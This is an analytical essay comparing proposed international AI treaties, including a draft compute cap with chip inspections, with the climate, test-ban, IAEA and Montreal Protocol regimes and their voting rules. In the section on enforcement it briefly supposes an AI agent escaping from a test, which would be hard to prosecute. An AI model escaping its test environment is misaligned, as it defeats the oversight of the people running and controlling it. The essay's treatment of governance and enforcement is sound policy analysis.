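The most detailed draft is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at almost any intellectual task. The agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and require developers to declare runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP before starting them.

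Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 38 times as much computation as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing AI applications, but developers could not train new models on that scale.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach the reporting level in

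$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or 18 days. It would need about five years to reach the forbidden level, so inspectors could reasonably leave a small university cluster alone. They would have more trouble with someone who secretly linked hundreds of small clusters over the internet.

Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. They also suggest keeping such details out of the main agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, left each country to work out the details of inspections with the IAEA.

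Because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing, the draft also bans some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce such a ban, using the 2025 draft as its example. The ban might cover methods for training a model across scattered computers, since these would undermine the checks on chips. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because inspectors can count processors but a better algorithm may fit on a few pages. Examining a laboratory closely enough to find one could also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

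The same paper notes that the choice of inspectors affects both security and political support. A technical body could employ inspectors from certain signatory countries. If they were all American or Chinese, each government could watch the other, but a country such as Kenya would have to trust their findings. A team from more countries would be more credible to the rest of the world, but the United States and China would probably fear more leaks.

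*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with more power to change the rules. The United States, China and any other countries able to make advanced chips would negotiate first. Owners of large computing facilities would report their use to both a national regulator and the agency, and eventually the hardware would report directly. The agency would agree on compute limits with the signatories, which would then give the limits legal force in each country. It could lower the limits when better algorithms made a given amount of computing more dangerous.

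Other countries could join later and get technical help, while export controls would keep advanced chips from those that refused. A country without chip factories would therefore face much the same choice as one that joins FATF's system late. It could accept rules that others wrote, which might make it safer, or lose access to something it needs.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes its principles partly from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention and proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development. The researchers' texts are more exact about what inspectors would do, but they require far more than any government behind the Finnish-Norwegian call has so far supported.

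### The climate convention: from principles to limits

The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, set binding targets for industrialised countries but none for developing countries, including China and India.

The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17%. Russia ratified it in late 2004, and it entered into force in February 2005. Countries began counting emissions towards their targets only in January 2008, more than 15 years after they had signed the convention.

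At the same pace, an AI convention signed in 2028 would produce its first binding limits in 2043. Obligations do not always take so long to follow a framework, and an AI protocol might be much cheaper for governments to carry out than changing their energy supply. But Singapore's proposal would still need a deadline for the first protocol, or at least a few useful duties in the convention itself.

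### The test-ban treaty: forty-four possible vetoes

The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. More than 170 states have ratified it, but thirty years later it is still not in force. Its drafters required ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the final negotiations. Nine of these have not ratified or have withdrawn their ratification: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

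The drafters included the requirement because a nuclear power would not want to give up testing while its rivals could continue. An AI treaty with the same requirement for the United States and China would assure each government that it would not have to restrain its developers alone. It would also let either government keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone.

Making a treaty's entry into force depend on computing power, as Kyoto's depended on emissions, would not avoid the problem. If the treaty needed ratification by states with 55% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, the United States could block it alone with its three-quarters share but China could not, which China would be very unlikely to accept. Negotiators could instead apply this condition only to the most demanding duties, such as limits on training AI models. Duties to report incidents or train evaluators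 could start once 40 or 50 states had ratified, even without the United States and China.

The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but its preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Signatories to an AI convention could similarly build a common system for AI incident reports before it took effect. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty until it enters into force, and an AI agency would probably face the same limit on access to AI laboratories.

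### The IAEA: inspections by agreement

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute entered into force in July 1957, so governments can set up a technical agency in under four years. The IAEA gained a broad right to inspect only after the NPT, under which most countries agreed to inspections, entered into force in 1970.

The IAEA's inspectors work under an agreement with each state. The NPT requires parties without nuclear weapons to sign one that covers all their nuclear material. It does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to do so, and they let the agency inspect only civilian sites or materials they have offered. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected the material Iraq had declared. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each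 state decides whether to accept it.

An AI agency that started in this way could compare the chips in a declared data centre with sales records, or check whether the centre's electricity use matched the owner's report. It would have difficulty with undeclared data centres. Inspecting every state except the most advanced would also leave out the developers of most frontier models. Covering those developers would require the United States and China to accept checks of a kind that the nuclear powers never accepted for their own weapons.

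The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates about 13 states that are the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. All the agency's members elect the other 22, with a set number from each region. The designated states usually include China, India and South Africa, none of which is an OECD member. If an AI agency chose its board the same way, India, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates might regularly get a designated seat for technical strength, while Kenya and Chad would have to compete for an elected one.

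No state has a veto on the IAEA's board. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency has few penalties beyond withdrawing its help and suspending a member's rights, so serious cases go to the Council. An AI agency with the same arrangement could publicly find that an American or Chinese developer had broken the rules with its government's knowledge, but that government could veto any penalty in the Council.

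### Autonomous weapons: the cost of consensus

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing a treaty on AI weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. A UN human rights expert raised the issue in 2013, as Renata Dwan recalled on Goldberg's podcast. Talks began in Geneva the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

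That convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, around 100 countries favoured adopting binding rules fairly soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Mexico and Austria, had proposed starting formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference replaced it with "develop".

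A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She may be right, but by 2028 the talks will have lasted 14 years without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

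The voting rule explains much of the difference between this result and the one in New York a month earlier. The New York vote took place in a General Assembly committee that decides by majority, and 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In Geneva, a single party could have blocked the new mandate. States that favour a ban could leave the Geneva forum and write a treaty without the states that oppose one. Governments did that with landmines in the 1990s and had a treaty in force by 1999, though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

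Military systems are a particularly difficult subject, so a convention on civilian AI might well go faster. Requiring consensus for every decision would still be a mistake. The leading AI states would probably insist on consensus, since a majority vote could produce rules that apply mostly to their companies. Negotiators would therefore need to offer them another form of protection.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its rules

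The ozone treaties are one example of a framework convention followed by a protocol with firm duties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed few such duties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their production and use of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the convention.

Scientists soon concluded that the first cuts were too small. The parties could tighten them without a new treaty, because Article 2.9 of the protocol lets them "adjust" the limits for chemicals it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including more than half of the developing countries and more than half of the other parties that vote.

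Suppose 150 developing and 50 industrialised parties all vote, and that 140 developing and 20 industrialised parties are in favour. Then

$$\frac{140+20}{200} = 80\% > \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \frac{140}{150} \approx 93\% > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{20}{50} = 40\% < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The adjustment fails despite having four-fifths of the votes, because it needs at least six more industrialised parties. A narrow majority in each group is not enough either, since 76 developing and 26 industrialised parties would have only 102 votes, or 51% of the total.

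In this example, 25 industrialised parties can block an adjustment, because the rest would not be more than half of their group. Developing countries need 67 votes to block one, which leaves 133 in favour, just short of two-thirds. No single country has a veto. The original 1987 rule gave the largest users of the chemicals more weight, because it required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to replace it with the two-group rule.

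An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice. Parliaments do not have to ratify it, because their countries accepted the procedure when they joined. For example, in September 2007 the parties brought forward the final date for developing countries to phase out HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030. The change took effect the following May. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one government to block one.

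Adding a new group of chemicals, however, takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

An AI treaty could make the same division. The parties could adjust a threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP within months, but would need an amendment to extend the treaty from training models to running them. The drafters should therefore include from the start any type of duty they expect to need, even if it is too mild to affect anyone at first.

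They would also have to decide how to divide the parties. If the group with special protection contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it contained ten states with significant AI companies, six could agree to a change that the United States or China opposed. The wider group would make better rules possible but give the two leading states less reason to join. Dividing the parties into developing and industrialised countries would not settle this, because China has long sided with developing countries in UN negotiations but has some of the world's strongest AI companies.

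### The fund and why countries joined

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply with its main limits. The parties also created a fund for them in London in 1990, when they changed the voting rule. Industrialised countries pay into the fund, which has provided more than $4 billion to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer chemical. Seven developing and seven other countries sit on its executive committee, so the donors cannot decide alone how to spend the money.

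China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund's creation. Parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries another reason to join. Every UN member eventually joined.

An AI fund could pay for evaluators, secure testing laboratories and incident-response teams. It would make the Finnish-Norwegian call's promise of expertise in every region more credible than a general appeal for donations would. Companies would be harder to persuade. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could hope to sell the substitutes, but a developer whose best model fails a safety test may have no safer product that earns as much. The Montreal Protocol's fund also paid for changes at known factories, whereas AI systems change too quickly for anyone to calculate the cost of compliance ten years ahead.

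### Delay, absent powers and unused law

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the Finnish-Norwegian call as too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency, in a report carried by cash.ch, that governments were losing control over companies, not over a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies could carry on as before. He argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

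His criticism applies directly to many of the signatories. Ten of the 22 signatures came from leaders of EU states or from the Commission's president. The EU already has a law with large fines, but the Commission has so far used it only to ask questions. These leaders could give the AI Office more staff, or support it in a dispute with a developer, without waiting for an international institution.

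But enforcement also has gaps. Hacking laws usually require prosecutors to prove that a person intended the break-in, which is difficult if an AI agent escaped from a test. The EU's powers over models still in testing are disputed, and countries outside the EU cannot see what the Commission learns. A treaty duty to share incident reports would give those countries some of this information and give prosecutors better evidence. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, but the same small group of officials often does both jobs. If they have to choose, Spielkamp's order is better.

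Delay is also a weaker objection to some parts of the proposal than to others. Governments could agree on a format for incident reports before any treaty, and the framework that the Bridgetown summit called for is due in a year. The Montreal Protocol came only two and a half years after its framework convention, but the main producers were then coming to accept controls. In AI, the US government rejects a global regulator, and China has put its own organisation first. Without one of them, a convention could still train evaluators and collect reports, but it could do little about the models that most worry its supporters.

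States that stay out of a treaty can join later, as China and France did with the NPT in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force. The treaty had shaped other countries' behaviour long before then. An AI convention could similarly establish test methods that later become the obvious basis for an American-Chinese deal. That would be valuable, but slow for a technology whose developers release new frontier models several times a year.

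Developing countries also have reason to be careful because an agreement that capped training at today's level would preserve the lead of companies that already had frontier models, much as the NPT left five states with nuclear weapons. It would confirm the suspicion, which Dwan described, that safety can be a way to deny others the technology. Supporters of a cap can reply that poorer countries would suffer at least as much from an AI disaster, and that a cap need not restrict the use of safe models. Kenya and South Africa evidently found the call acceptable, but it promises access to benefits and expertise and contains no cap. They might find a draft like that of Scher and colleagues less acceptable, especially if it reserved the inspectors' jobs for a few technically advanced states.

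### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Nobody. A convention would bind the states that ratified it, and companies only through those states' laws.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** Not yet. The call asks companies to test their models but puts no legal duty on them. A treaty would reach most of them only if the United States and China joined.
3. **What happens on a breach?** Nothing today. An agency like the IAEA could report a state to the Security Council, where either of the leading AI powers could veto a penalty.
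4. **How long did it take?** The call is two months old and has produced no duty. The ozone treaties went from framework to obligations in under four years and the climate treaties in more than 15. The test-ban treaty is still waiting after 30.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Seven signed the call, and Singapore put forward the idea of a convention. In UN negotiations all of them could draft and vote. Under a rule like Montreal's, Chad could help a group of developing countries to block a change, while China could take much of a treaty's value away by staying out.
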